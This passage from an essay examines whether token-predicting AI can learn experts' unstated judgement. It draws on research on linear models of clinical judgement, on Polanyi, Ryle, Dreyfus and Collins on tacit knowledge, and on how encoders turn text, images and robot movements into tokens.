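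Yntema and Torgerson designed an experiment in which the correct judgements were non-linear. Participants learned to estimate the value of ellipses from three cues: size, shape and greyness. The true value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are the cues, so the weight of each cue depended entirely on the other two. Goldberg reports that after long training one participant's estimates correlated 0.84 with the true values, while a linear model of his estimates correlated 0.89 with the true values. According to Dawes, adding the three cues would have given a correlation of 0.97.

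A sum does so well here because a higher value on any cue always raises the true value, whatever the other cues are. The products only change how much it rises. If the values of each cue are spread evenly from 1 to 6, a sum accounts for about 94% of the variation in the true values. Dawes expects linear models to succeed whenever raising a cue moves the outcome in the same direction regardless of the other cues. They should fit reversals like the nurse's less well.

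### Who chose the cues

In most of these studies, the researchers reduced each case to a short list of numbers before the expert saw it. Those studies therefore tested only how experts combine information. They left out noticing the relevant signs, which is the part of judgement that fire officers and neonatal nurses seem to be best at.

Dawes thinks people are bad at combining their observations into an overall judgement. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated several features of each slide, then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the feature ratings did predict survival when a regression combined them. The pathologists had seen what mattered but failed to put it together. The regression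 could do so, but it needed their readings of the slides.

Karelaia and Hogarth compared tasks in which researchers supplied the cues with tasks in which people had to find or assess the cues themselves. C averaged 0.03 when the researchers supplied them and 0.13 when they didn't, and the models' advantage fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that people were using information the researchers had left out of the equations. C can therefore rise for two reasons that people debating machines need to separate. The judge may be combining the listed cues in a valid non-linear way, or may know something relevant that isn't on the list, as in Meehl's example of a person who has just broken a leg.

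The result can also depend on how researchers code the cues. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios that the officers had requested. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their linear models 72%, and 77% of the officers did better than their own model. Dawes calls this the only published exception he knew of to the success of bootstrapping. But many of the ratios were very unevenly distributed, with a few extreme values. When Goldberg rescaled them before fitting the models, 72% of the models did better than the officers. The rescaling transforms each cue non-linearly before the equation adds them up, so whether a judgement counts as linear depends partly on the scale used for the cues.

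### Signs of configural judgement in the same data

Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, re-examined Meehl's 29 psychologists with a more sensitive test. He suspected that clinical training teaches people to concentrate on signs of illness, which would lead psychologists to give the most abnormal scores extra weight. For example, two patients might have the same average on two tests, one with two moderate scores and the other with one very high score and one low. A psychologist who adds the scores would rate them the same, but one who gives the very high score extra weight would rate the second patient as more ill.

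Ganzach added one term to the linear equation, a measure of how widely a patient's scores were scattered around their average. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, more scatter went with a more severe rating, a link very unlikely to be due to chance. The other four were all trainees, and the effect was about 50% larger among the 13 staff psychologists than among the 16 trainees. Earlier analyses of the same ratings had found no systematic difference between the two groups.

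This is good evidence that experts' judgement has a non-linear part that linear models leave out, and that this part grows with experience. But it is very small. On average, the linear equation and the scatter term together explained 58% of the variation in a psychologist's ratings, and the scatter term contributed one percentage point of that.

The extra weight on scatter did not visibly improve accuracy either. Meehl had predicted that a linear formula would do better than beginners and that skilled clinicians, by reading the pattern, would do better than the formula. But the staff psychologists and the trainees were about equally accurate (0.285 and 0.281). Scatter also had no detectable relation to the hospitals' diagnoses, and if there really was none, the extra weight was a bias. However, Ganzach calculates that his test had less than a 10% chance of detecting such a relation, because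 the scores predicted the diagnoses so weakly. The experts may therefore have known something that these data are too noisy to confirm.

Ganzach's link with scatter could also arise if psychologists' alarm grows faster as each score gets higher, so that a rise from 80 to 90 counts for more than a rise from 50 to 60, whatever the other scores are. Their judgement would then be non-linear but not configural. Ganzach prefers his own explanation because it is simpler and fits other findings, but the ratings alone don't rule out this one.

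### What non-linearity adds to the case against machines

If experts' judgement turned out to be strongly non-linear after all, that would be a good reason not to copy it with a sum. But neural networks aren't limited to sums, so it wouldn't show that they can't copy it. The argument that machines can't do what experts do because experts don't just add up cues works only against the equations of Goldberg's time.

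Non-linearity does increase the amount of data a machine needs. Goldberg's smallest models had eleven weights to estimate, and 86 patients were enough for most of them to do better than the psychologists. But eleven scores form 55 pairs and 165 groups of three. If any of these might matter, a network needs many examples to distinguish a real pattern from a coincidence, and the combinations that signal a rare emergency will be scarce in any hospital's records. Experts face the same problem because they see few such cases too.

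The gain from fitting non-linear patterns depends on the task. After setting aside one unusually large study, Grove and Meehl found that formulas in which one cue changes the effect of another had only a slightly bigger advantage over clinicians than other formulas did. The difference was about two percentage points in the share of correct predictions. Those formulas were simple by current standards, so a network might gain more. Still, the result shows that many important predictions don't require a person or a machine to read subtle patterns.

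A linear model can't reproduce most of an expert's inconsistency, but a token predictor trained on the expert's verdicts can, because it learns how often the expert gave each verdict on similar cases. If the software picks verdicts at random in those proportions, it will be about as inconsistent as the expert. If it always gives the most likely verdict, it removes much of the inconsistency, as Goldberg's equations did.

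None of this helps with cues that nobody has recorded. The equation for Hodgkin's disease needed pathologists to identify features on the slides, and a machine that replaced them would have to learn to detect those features in the images. That would be just as hard whether the features should then be added or multiplied.

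## Whether knowledge that cannot be stated can still be learned

Some philosophers have concluded that machines cannot have skills that people cannot put into words, such as a firefighter's sense that a roof is unsafe. Most of their arguments date from a time when giving a machine knowledge meant writing rules for it. Programmers built the expert systems of the 1980s, for example, by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules. A neural network learns from examples instead, so nobody has to state the rules. Even a sound argument about rule-based machines may therefore not apply to neural networks.

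### Attending from the parts to the whole

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi tried to explain why people can't put their tacit knowledge into words. He pointed out that someone who recognises a friend relies on particulars such as the shape of the nose and the set of the eyes, but her attention is on the face. In his terms, she attends from the particulars to the whole. A blind man with a stick feels pressure against his palm but attends to the kerb at the stick's tip. If a pianist starts watching her fingers, her playing falters, because she can rely on the particulars only while attending to something else.

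If Polanyi is right, a list of features can't replace the skill of recognizing a face. "Long nose, close-set eyes" fits thousands of people, and it helps only someone who can already find the nose and judge whether it is long. This is a good argument against a machine that has only rules.

The argument from unstated knowledge is much weaker against a machine that learns. A network trained on photographs combines many small details into one verdict, as people do, without anyone listing them. Such networks now routinely unlock phones by recognising faces, which was Polanyi's main example of knowledge we can't put into words. He also described medical students learning to read chest X-rays. At first they can't see what the radiologist is talking about, but after some weeks of looking and listening they begin to see it. A network trained on scans and radiologists' reports learns from similar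 material, though it can't ask questions.

Polanyi would probably have denied that the network knows anything. For him, knowing was a personal act in which someone commits to the belief that there is something to discover. This is an objection to mechanistic capture, but it gives no reason to expect the network to misidentify the face.

"Cannot tell" also has two readings. Malik (2021), in *Tacit Knowing*, takes them from the work of Georg Hans Neuweg. On the weak reading, the person who has the knowledge can't state it, but an observer might. On the strong reading, nobody could ever state it. Malik illustrates the weak reading with a cyclist who obeys laws of physics she has never heard of. A physicist can write down what she does. To stay balanced while leaning at an angle θ at speed v, she must steer along a curve of radius r such that

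$$\frac{1}{r} = \frac{g\tan\theta}{v^2}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Polanyi knew this rule and thought it no help in learning to ride. According to Malik, he held the strong view.

On the weak reading, even a machine that follows written rules is possible, because an observer may supply the rules, as Goldberg did when he fitted equations to psychologists' ratings. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) claims that language models can now act as the observer and put experts' unspoken knowledge into words. On the strong reading, nobody can write the rules, but a machine may still be able to learn without them.

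Malik also holds that tacit knowing always shows itself somehow in what a person does, and so doubts that Plato's *Meno* offers a good case of it. In the dialogue, Socrates questions a slave with no training in geometry until the slave solves a problem, and Plato concludes that the slave had the knowledge all along. Malik objects that the slave showed no sign of it beforehand. If Malik is right about tacit knowing, it always leaves something from which a learner could in principle learn, although nobody may have recorded it.

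### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first considering a truth and then applying it. Suppose a nurse acts intelligently only if she first considers the proposition that a quiet patient with laboured breathing is in danger. She can also consider propositions well or badly, since she has to pick this one out of thousands and see that it applies. To do that intelligently, she would first have to consider another proposition about which propositions to consider, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something can't consist in knowing that certain things are true.

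Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that people use their knowledge of facts without considering those facts first. Someone who turns a doorknob knows that this opens the door but doesn't have to think about it, so the regress never starts. Stanley and Williamson argue that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a certain way of moving is a way to ride. They add that the rider must grasp that way "practically", not just from a description. Critics object that grasping it "practically" is just having the ability to ride.

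Neither Ryle's account of skill nor Stanley and Williamson's counts against a machine that learns. If Ryle is right, skill doesn't consist of propositions, so a network is no worse off for having none written into it. Even if skill is knowledge of facts, as Stanley and Williamson argue, the practical grasp of those facts may be impossible to put into words that would teach a beginner.

Ryle's regress causes trouble for machines with written rules when they face a situation that the programmers didn't foresee. The machine has to choose which rule matters, and the programmers can only give it more rules for choosing. Following a rule doesn't cause a regress, because a processor carries out an instruction without looking up how to carry out instructions.

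### From "cannot be codified" to "cannot be encoded"

The argument against token predictors needs to get from "nobody can state the rule" to "no machine can learn the skill from data". To see why this doesn't follow, let x be the record of a situation and J(x) the expert's verdict on it. Learning the judgement means starting from pairs of records and verdicts,

$$(x_1, J(x_1)),\ (x_2, J(x_2)),\ \dots,\ (x_n, J(x_n)),$$

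and finding a function f that agrees with J on new cases. For this to work, the records must contain what the expert goes by, or something that varies with it. There must be enough examples, and the new cases must be sufficiently like the old ones. Nobody has to be able to state the rule.

Nobody can write down a rule that covers every way people handwrite a 7 and excludes every 1. But people can label thousands of scanned digits, and a network trained on those labels sorts new digits very accurately. Some philosophers hold that no set of principles could codify moral judgement either. Even if they are right, a network might still learn moral judgement from examples.

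A defender of Polanyi might reply that the trained network is itself a formula, since its weights are a finite list of numbers and anyone patient enough could do the arithmetic by hand. If the network matched the expert's verdicts, the expert's knowledge would therefore be statable, and so not a counterexample to Polanyi's view. But the defender would then be giving up the claim that machines can't capture the judgement. The reply also uses "stating" in a very broad sense, since nobody would learn to recognise a bad roof by reading billions of numbers. The strong reading is most plausible as a claim about what people can learn by being told, and that doesn't limit what a machine can learn from examples.

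Token-predicting AI still cannot learn some wordless skills because the information they depend on was never recorded. The commander judged the factory roof by how it felt under his feet, and no written report contains that sensation. A sensor might supply the missing data in such cases.

### Which rule the examples teach

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, a difficulty that Saul Kripke developed in 1982 from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule Kripke calls "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. When asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125, but nothing in her past answers shows that she was following addition rather than quus. Telling her the rule in words doesn't settle the matter, because a sceptic can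 reinterpret the words too.

A written rule doesn't settle how to apply it, and a set of examples can fit more than one rule. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It might tell them apart by pointed and floppy ears or by slit and round pupils, and its answers may fit both. She also recounts a real case in which an image classifier recognised horses by a watermark. Every horse picture in the training and test sets had one, so the classifier scored well and nobody noticed.

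People learn from limited examples too. Wittgenstein's answer, roughly, was that people continue in the same way because they share natural reactions, training and a practice in which others correct them. How a network continues depends on its design and training, so the puzzle doesn't rule out that it would continue as an expert would. The puzzle does show that agreement on past cases can't prove agreement on new ones, for a trainee or a machine. But a teacher has better grounds for confidence in the trainee, who is much more like the teacher.

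### Rules at work without being written down

Martin Davies, a philosopher of mind, proposed in 1990 that one way to tell which rule a system follows is to look at what causes its answers. He was partly answering W. V. Quine, who had asked how speakers can be following one set of grammatical rules if they can't state any and several sets fit what they say. Davies placed tacit knowledge between storing a rule to look up and merely behaving in a way that fits the rule. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes the view, then standard among neural network researchers, that a rule-based theory describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour but doesn't explain it.

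For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a structure inside it does the work the rule describes, even though the rule isn't written there. He set three conditions, which Budding explains with an imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks in Paris and Berlin:

1. **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs must have meanings. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "Paris" do.
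2. **Causal systematicity.** Inputs that share a meaning must reach their output through a shared mechanism. One mechanism should produce "Paris" for every sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is.
3. **Syntactic structure.** Those inputs must have some property in common, in the form they take inside the system, that brings the shared mechanism into play. "Syntactic" here has nothing to do with grammar.

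A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give the same answers but would fail the second condition. Experimenters can tell whether a network has memorised the sentences or uses a shared mechanism by altering parts of it. Altering a shared mechanism changes every answer about the tower, but altering one memorised sentence changes only the answer that depends on it.

Davies denied that typical neural networks meet the third condition. They represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context, so "coffee" produces different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". He argued that if the inputs share no exact property, nothing ensures that they trigger the same mechanism, so the second condition fails too.

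Budding argues that large language models meet all three conditions if we weaken the third. The models turn words into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings. She thinks this similarity can substitute for an identical property by making the model process related inputs in the same way.

Her evidence comes from experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it lost a fact, then restored parts of the activity until the right answer came back. This pointed to certain modules in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues treated a module as a memory that takes in a pattern for the subject, called a key, and returns a pattern for its properties, called a value. If the matrix W holds the module's weights, k is the key for the Eiffel Tower and v its value, then Wk = v. To move the tower,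 they worked out a value v* that would make the model name another city and changed the weights so that the old key produced it. A simplified version of the edit is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\mathsf T}}{k^{\mathsf T}k}$$

which gives W′k = v*. For any other key u, the edit changes the module's output by the same amount multiplied by

$$\frac{k^{\mathsf T}u}{k^{\mathsf T}k}$$

This fraction is close to 1 when u is nearly the same as k, as it may be when another sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower. It is zero when the two keys are at right angles, as they ideally would be for an unrelated landmark. Closeness between keys therefore partly fills the role that Davies wanted an identical property to fill.

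In Budding's example, the edited model places the tower in Berlin and writes that people walking to it pass the Brandenburg Gate. Changing one stored sentence wouldn't have that effect.

Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to rephrased sentences, and others altered unrelated facts. A later study by Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places Meng and colleagues had identified. This is a serious problem for her argument because if an edit works almost anywhere, its success may show only that researchers can add a shared mechanism, not that the model already had one there.

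Even if Budding is right, she hasn't refuted Polanyi, because Davies means something else by "tacit knowledge". Davies asks how a system holds a rule, while Polanyi asks whether the knower can put the knowledge into words. GPT-J may tacitly know, in Davies's sense, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, since nobody can read that fact directly from the weights. But anyone can state the fact, so it is unlike the knowledge a fire officer tries and fails to explain. Budding also leaves open whether what the model has counts as knowledge in any stronger sense.

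Her argument does help against a different claim, that a network without written rules can only repeat memorised answers. Such a network could instead have a shared internal structure that lets it apply a learned judgement to new cases.

### Dreyfus and the body

Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued that skilled people see what to do without first collecting facts and working it out. A driver, for example, sees a gap in the traffic as a chance to pull out. Which facts matter depends on the situation, and almost any fact could matter in some situation. A programmer who writes rules for recognising the situation must also specify which facts bear on that, which requires more rules, and so on without end. This argument is close to Ryle's regress, and it is a strong objection to machines that follow written rules.

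Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, recalls that Dreyfus became notorious for predicting, wrongly, that no computer would beat a grandmaster. Dreyfus thought that grandmasters take in the board as a whole, while computers could only search through possible moves, whose number grows rapidly as they look further ahead. But searching a little further ahead and estimating how strong a position is turned out to be enough. Even if Dreyfus was right about how grandmasters think, a machine didn't have to think that way to beat them.

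In a 1988 article, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart accepted that neural networks don't need written rules, but pointed out that a network must still generalise from its examples as people would. They argued that to learn this from its own experience, a network would have to share people's sense of what is appropriate. That means having human needs and emotions, and a body that can move and get hurt like a human body.

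This argument holds even if we distinguish codifying from encoding, because it doesn't depend on anyone's failure to state a rule. A machine might learn the wrong rule among the many that fit its examples, because it lacks the needs that make some similarities important to a frightened, hungry or tired creature.

However, the Dreyfus brothers were contrasting this with a network whose trainer tells it which associations to make, and a language model is closer to such a network. It learns from the writing of people who had bodies and needs, which reflects what mattered to them. Nurses write about a patient's breathing far more often than the colour of the curtains. A model can pick up this sense of relevance second-hand. The argument from the body is therefore strongest in situations unlike any that people have written about, where the model has no needs of its own to guide it.

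Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied gravitational wave physicists for 45 years, thinks people can learn through language much of what Dreyfus thought required a body. He isn't a physicist, but he has twice passed a test in which he answered questions as though he were one. He also notes that people with severe physical disabilities become fluent speakers through conversation. These cases suggest that someone can learn to talk and judge like an expert without doing the expert's work. But all of these people have bodies, so the cases don't show that a body is unnecessary.

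### Knowledge that belongs to a group

Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, which he set out in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010):

- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't, because they keep it secret, don't realise that others need it, or don't yet understand it themselves.
- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the limits of human bodies and brains. Nobody can use the formula for balancing a bicycle while riding one, but a machine that calculates fast enough could.
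- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Cycling in traffic, for example, requires a feel for what local drivers expect.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give an example of the relational kind from the early days of a type of gas laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram usually put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who spent time with a successful group copied its way of mounting the capacitor, upside down above the laser. This kept one wire short, which matters because a long wire resists rapid changes in current. People could build a working laser without knowing why the arrangement mattered. Scientists later understood the reason and wrote it down.

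Relational and somatic knowledge therefore set no permanent limit on machines. Collins rests his case on collective knowledge, which *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) agrees is found in communities. His case is a strong objection to expert systems, because following a social rule well often means knowing when to break it, and customs change after programmers have written the rules.

Collins is less categorical about systems that learn. In his 2024 paper he writes that they come much closer to human socialisation than hand-written programs did, because they absorb language and could in principle keep up as it changes. But children first learn to speak within a family, where the adults call the same things by the same names, and Collins speculates that this is how children acquire a sense of truth. They learn to read later, whereas a language model starts with text, much of it false or contradictory,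 and its developers correct its behaviour afterwards. Collins thinks a machine might one day have the equivalent of a childhood if it could understand speech and recognise objects well enough for a family to bring it up.

Collins and Thorne apply the idea to expert judgement. Collins had sent a group of gravitational wave physicists a professional-looking paper by a physics professor who rejected the standard method of detecting the waves. The physicists recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it. Their reasons included never having heard of the author or the journal, the author's minor achievements in science, and the paper's resemblance to other attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to one another in small, closed groups, and that language models have no access to those conversations.

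But the physicists could state most of these reasons when asked, and an author's record and citations are public. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar standards from written sources. They worry that it would dismiss every radical idea, because a new idea starts with almost no support in print. Physicists know this risk, and one mentioned that they might miss an unknown Einstein.

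In April 2025, Collins and Thorne also tested 20 language models and a few people on a version of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a game show contestant picks one of three boxes. One contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens another box to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining box doubles the contestant's chance of winning the car. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. Every model advised switching. All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, which gives milk and meat and doesn't need petrol.

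This fits the Dreyfus brothers' argument fairly well, since the people, who get hungry, understood why the goat mattered. But the comparison was uneven. Collins and Thorne first explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people, which gave them reason to look for what was different about the new one. The researchers discarded four of the 14 replies, including two that gave no explanation. The models were also early by 2026 standards, and several came from the same companies.

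Collins and Thorne argue that models later solve such puzzles largely because people have discussed them online or developers have inserted the answer. ChatGPT once failed a version in which the boxes had glass doors, but it succeeded after people had written about it. Collins then invented a variation in which the doors were opaque but the goats left droppings on their way in. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit they don't know how. Unless someone had already published that puzzle, this counts against their explanation.

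Their argument about conversation depends partly on missing data, and they concede that this could change. They can imagine a model joining a group of physicists and learning from what it hears, as Collins did, but they think it would also need something like a general apprenticeship in physics.

Collins's claim that collective knowledge requires living in a society poses a harder problem for machines. Physicists learn which ideas their field takes seriously, but they also help decide this by arguing, changing their minds and choosing what to follow up. A model might predict all their verdicts correctly and still have no part in that decision unless physicists take its verdicts into account.

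## How sights, sounds and movements become tokens, and what is lost

To learn a skill that nobody can put into words, a machine needs records that contain what the skill depends on. A token predictor also needs those records converted into tokens, which are items from a list. How much of the look of a face or the feel of a roof survives depends on the encoder, the software that does the conversion.

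### Text

Many language models use byte pair encoding. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method merges sequences that often occur together into new tokens. Suppose the list of tokens starts with single characters, and the training text contains "pain" four times, "pale" five times, "paler" twice and "pallor" three times.

1. The most common pair is "p" followed by "a", with 14 occurrences, so "pa" joins the list.
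2. Now "pa" followed by "l" is the most common, with ten, so "pal" joins.
3. Then "pal" followed by "e" occurs seven times, so "pale" joins.

With these merges, the software cuts the note "paler, in pain" into ten tokens: "pale", "r", a comma, a space, "i", "n", another space, "pa", "i" and "n". A real tokeniser makes thousands of merges and would need about half as many tokens. Either way, joining the tokens gives back the exact note, so this encoder loses nothing. Any important detail about the patient that is missing from the note, such as which of the many shades of skin "paler" refers to, was lost when the nurse wrote it.

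### Images and sound

Images need a different method, because two photographs of the same face almost never contain identical numbers. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017) introduced one that many later systems use:

1. A neural network turns the image into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), each tied to a patch of the picture.
2. The software compares each vector with every entry in a codebook, a fixed-length list of vectors learned in training.
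3. It replaces the vector with the number of the nearest entry. That number is the token.
4. A second network rebuilds the image from the chosen entries. Training adjusts both networks and the codebook to make the copy resemble the original.

If h is the vector for a patch and $e_j$ is the j-th codebook entry, the token is

$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert h - e_j \rVert^2$$

Suppose a toy codebook contains the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), numbered 1 to 3. A patch with the vector (0.8, 0.3) has squared distances of 0.73, 0.13 and 1.13 from them, so it becomes token 2, the nearest. A patch with the vector (0.9, 0.1) also becomes token 2, and no later part of the system can distinguish the two patches. If one showed healthy skin and the other slightly grey skin, the encoder has discarded the difference in colour that the nurse noticed.

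Real codebooks are much larger. The one in *Vector quantization loss analysis in VQGANs* (2023) has 1,024 entries of 256 numbers each. Identifying one of 1,024 entries takes ten bits, while storing 256 numbers at the usual 32 bits each takes 8,192, so a patch loses a lot of detail unless one of the entries matches it closely. *Unsupervised acoustic unit discovery for speech synthesis using discrete latent-variable neural networks* (2019) applies the same look-up to speech. Images and speech both become rows of whole numbers, which a model can learn to predict just as it predicts text.

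Many current models take in images without using a codebook. They use what Pertsch and colleagues call "soft tokens", vectors that aren't rounded to the nearest codebook entry. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that places such visual tokens among the text tokens. The objection to reducing images to items from a fixed list therefore doesn't apply to these models' image input.

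### Movements

Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) turned models trained on text and images into robot controllers without adding any new parts. The researchers described each movement by eight numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, one for the gripper, and one that signals the end of the task. They divided the range of each continuous number into 256 equal bins and used the bin's number as a token, so a movement might begin "1 128 91 241". One of the underlying models already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. In the other, the researchers reassigned the 256 least-used tokens to the bins.

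The rounding error is easy to work out. If a command can lie between ℓ and u, and there are B bins, each bin has the width Δ = (u − ℓ)/B. The decoder in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) returns the middle of the bin, so it is off by at most half a width. For a joint command between −1 and 1 and 256 bins,

$$\Delta = \frac{2}{256} \approx 0.0078, \qquad \text{error} \le \frac{\Delta}{2} \approx 0.004$$

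A command of 0.3, for example, comes back as about 0.3008.

Whether an error of 0.004 matters depends on what the numbers stand for. If 1 means turning the joint by 5 degrees, the error is at most 0.02 degrees, which moves the end of a one-metre arm by a third of a millimetre. If 1 means 90 degrees, the end of the arm can be 6 millimetres off. An error that size is fine for picking up a towel, especially if a camera lets the robot correct itself at the next step, but it could easily be too much for putting a plug in a socket.

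Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ActionPiece*, point out that rounding can also distort the difference between two movements. Suppose a person shows the robot the same task twice, and the commands differ by 0.005 because the cup stood a little further left the second time. With 256 bins, the two commands may get the same token, which erases the adjustment, or tokens 0.008 apart, which exaggerates it. Learned codebooks can even reverse the adjustment. The robot then makes the wrong adjustment even if the model predicts every token correctly. Lian and colleagues trained an encoder to keep similar movements close together and different ones apart. In simulated tasks with changes the model hadn't trained on, the model succeeded 68.8% of the time with this encoder, 4.5 percentage points more than with the best rival encoder.

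An accurate encoding can be very hard to learn from. Pertsch and colleagues trained robots to fold T-shirts, which takes 14 commands 50 times a second. Binning makes each command a token, so each second becomes 700 tokens, and most of them barely differ from the token for the same joint a fiftieth of a second earlier. A model can therefore do well on next-token prediction by copying earlier tokens, without learning anything about folding. The robots trained this way made no progress on folding shirts or clearing a table.

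FAST, the encoder that Pertsch and colleagues proposed instead, first rewrites a stretch of movement as a sum of waves, from slow to fast, using the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress photographs. For example, four successive commands to one joint might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The transform (in its standard scaling) gives 0.5 for the average level, −0.22 for the slowest wave, 0 for the next and −0.02 for the fastest. FAST multiplies these by ten and rounds them to 5, −2, 0 and 0. Byte pair encoding then merges common combinations, such as runs of zeros, into single tokens. Decoding gives roughly 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38. In a longer stretch, each rounding error is spread over more commands, so it changes each one less.

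FAST encoded a second of shirt folding in only 53 tokens, and robots trained on those tokens learned the task. Pertsch and colleagues compared the encoders at similar rounding errors, so a lack of precision doesn't explain why the robots trained on binned movements failed. The FAST model also performed as well as a version that produced continuous movements, and training it took a fifth of the computing time. But it was slower to run, taking about 750 milliseconds to generate a second of movement, while the continuous version took 100.

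Many newer robot models don't output movements as tokens. π0.5, which *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes as still widely used, first learns from action tokens and later gains a separate module that starts from random numbers and refines them into a smooth movement. *The Compression Gap* (2026) argues that discrete tokens limit how much robot models gain from scaling up. However, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* uses an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, for 14 simulated tasks because the agent could solve some that the paper's π0.5-based controller could not. Language models can control robots without predicting each movement, by writing code or choosing among learned skills.

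Discrete and continuous controllers differ only in degree. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) notes that a robot encodes every movement digitally when it carries it out, so "continuous" commands also come in steps, though much finer ones.

### The limit on any encoder

Let X be the record of a case, such as a photograph of a patient, and let Y be the right answer, such as whether the patient is in danger. The mutual information I(Y;X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, on average. Let T be the tokens. The data-processing inequality states that if T is computed from X alone, then

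$$I(Y;T) \le I(Y;X)$$

In words, encoding can discard information about the right answer but can never add any. The reason is that T tells nothing new about Y to someone who already has X. X and T together therefore carry exactly as much information as X, and they must carry at least as much as T. The loss is whatever X could still tell someone who has only T:

$$I(Y;X) - I(Y;T) = I(Y;X \mid T)$$

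Suppose skin comes in four equally common shades, and patients with the two palest are in danger while the others are safe. Knowing a patient's shade then gives one bit of information about whether they are in danger, since the odds were even beforehand. An encoder that uses one token for the two palest shades and another for the other two keeps the whole bit. An encoder with three tokens, in which the two middle shades share one, keeps only half a bit despite having more tokens, because half of all patients get the shared token and are equally likely to be in danger or safe.

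*Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) measured this kind of loss in robot data, taking Y to be the verb that describes a movement. The original movements carried 1.26 bits of information about the verb. Three families of encoders all kept less, and the gap generally widened as compression increased. But an encoder designed to preserve the distinctions that verbs express closed the gap at every level of compression tested.

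A finer encoding can bring I(Y;T) as close to I(Y;X) as anyone likes, at the price of more tokens or a longer list. It can't go beyond I(Y;X), and the sensor that produced X has already discarded part of the scene. If S is the scene itself,

$$I(Y;T) \le I(Y;X) \le I(Y;S)$$

Storing a black-and-white photograph more precisely doesn't bring back the colour of the patient's lips, and a sharper picture of the factory roof doesn't show how it felt underfoot unless the roof visibly sagged. A model may have learned in training that roofs over fires are often weak, which helps it guess. But if a solid roof and a spongy one produce the same tokens, it has to give the same answer for both.

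The inequality sets only an upper limit. A model may still fail to learn to use the information in its tokens, as happened with the robots that couldn't fold shirts.

### What the records leave out

A model also needs examples of the right kind. *Beyond Reconstruction Error* (2026) trained six robot controllers on nine simulated tasks, and all six failed in every one of 50 attempts at a tenth task that was missing from their training. RT-2 learned its movements from data collected by 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. It could put objects next to a particular number or icon, which was not in the robot data, because it had learned to recognise these from the web. But its physical skills were limited to those in the robot data. New surroundings are less of a problem than new skills. A controller trained with FAST did simple jobs on three university campuses, in rooms that were not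 in its training data.

Language models allow a similar test of whether text contains enough about sensation and movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate about 4,400 English words on 18 features. Seven features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, didn't refer directly to the senses or movement. Six concerned the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concerned actions with parts of the body. The researchers compared how well each model agreed with individual people with how well those people agreed with each other. This table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less well.

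| Model | Trained on | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models trained only on text did best on features that people write about a lot. GPT-3.5's ratings of how pleasant words are had a correlation of 0.90 with people's average ratings, but the correlation was only 0.38 for how strongly a word involves the feet or legs (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, an earlier version of the study). Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may be weak on movement either because people seldom describe movements in writing or because learning about them requires a body, as the Dreyfus brothers would have expected.

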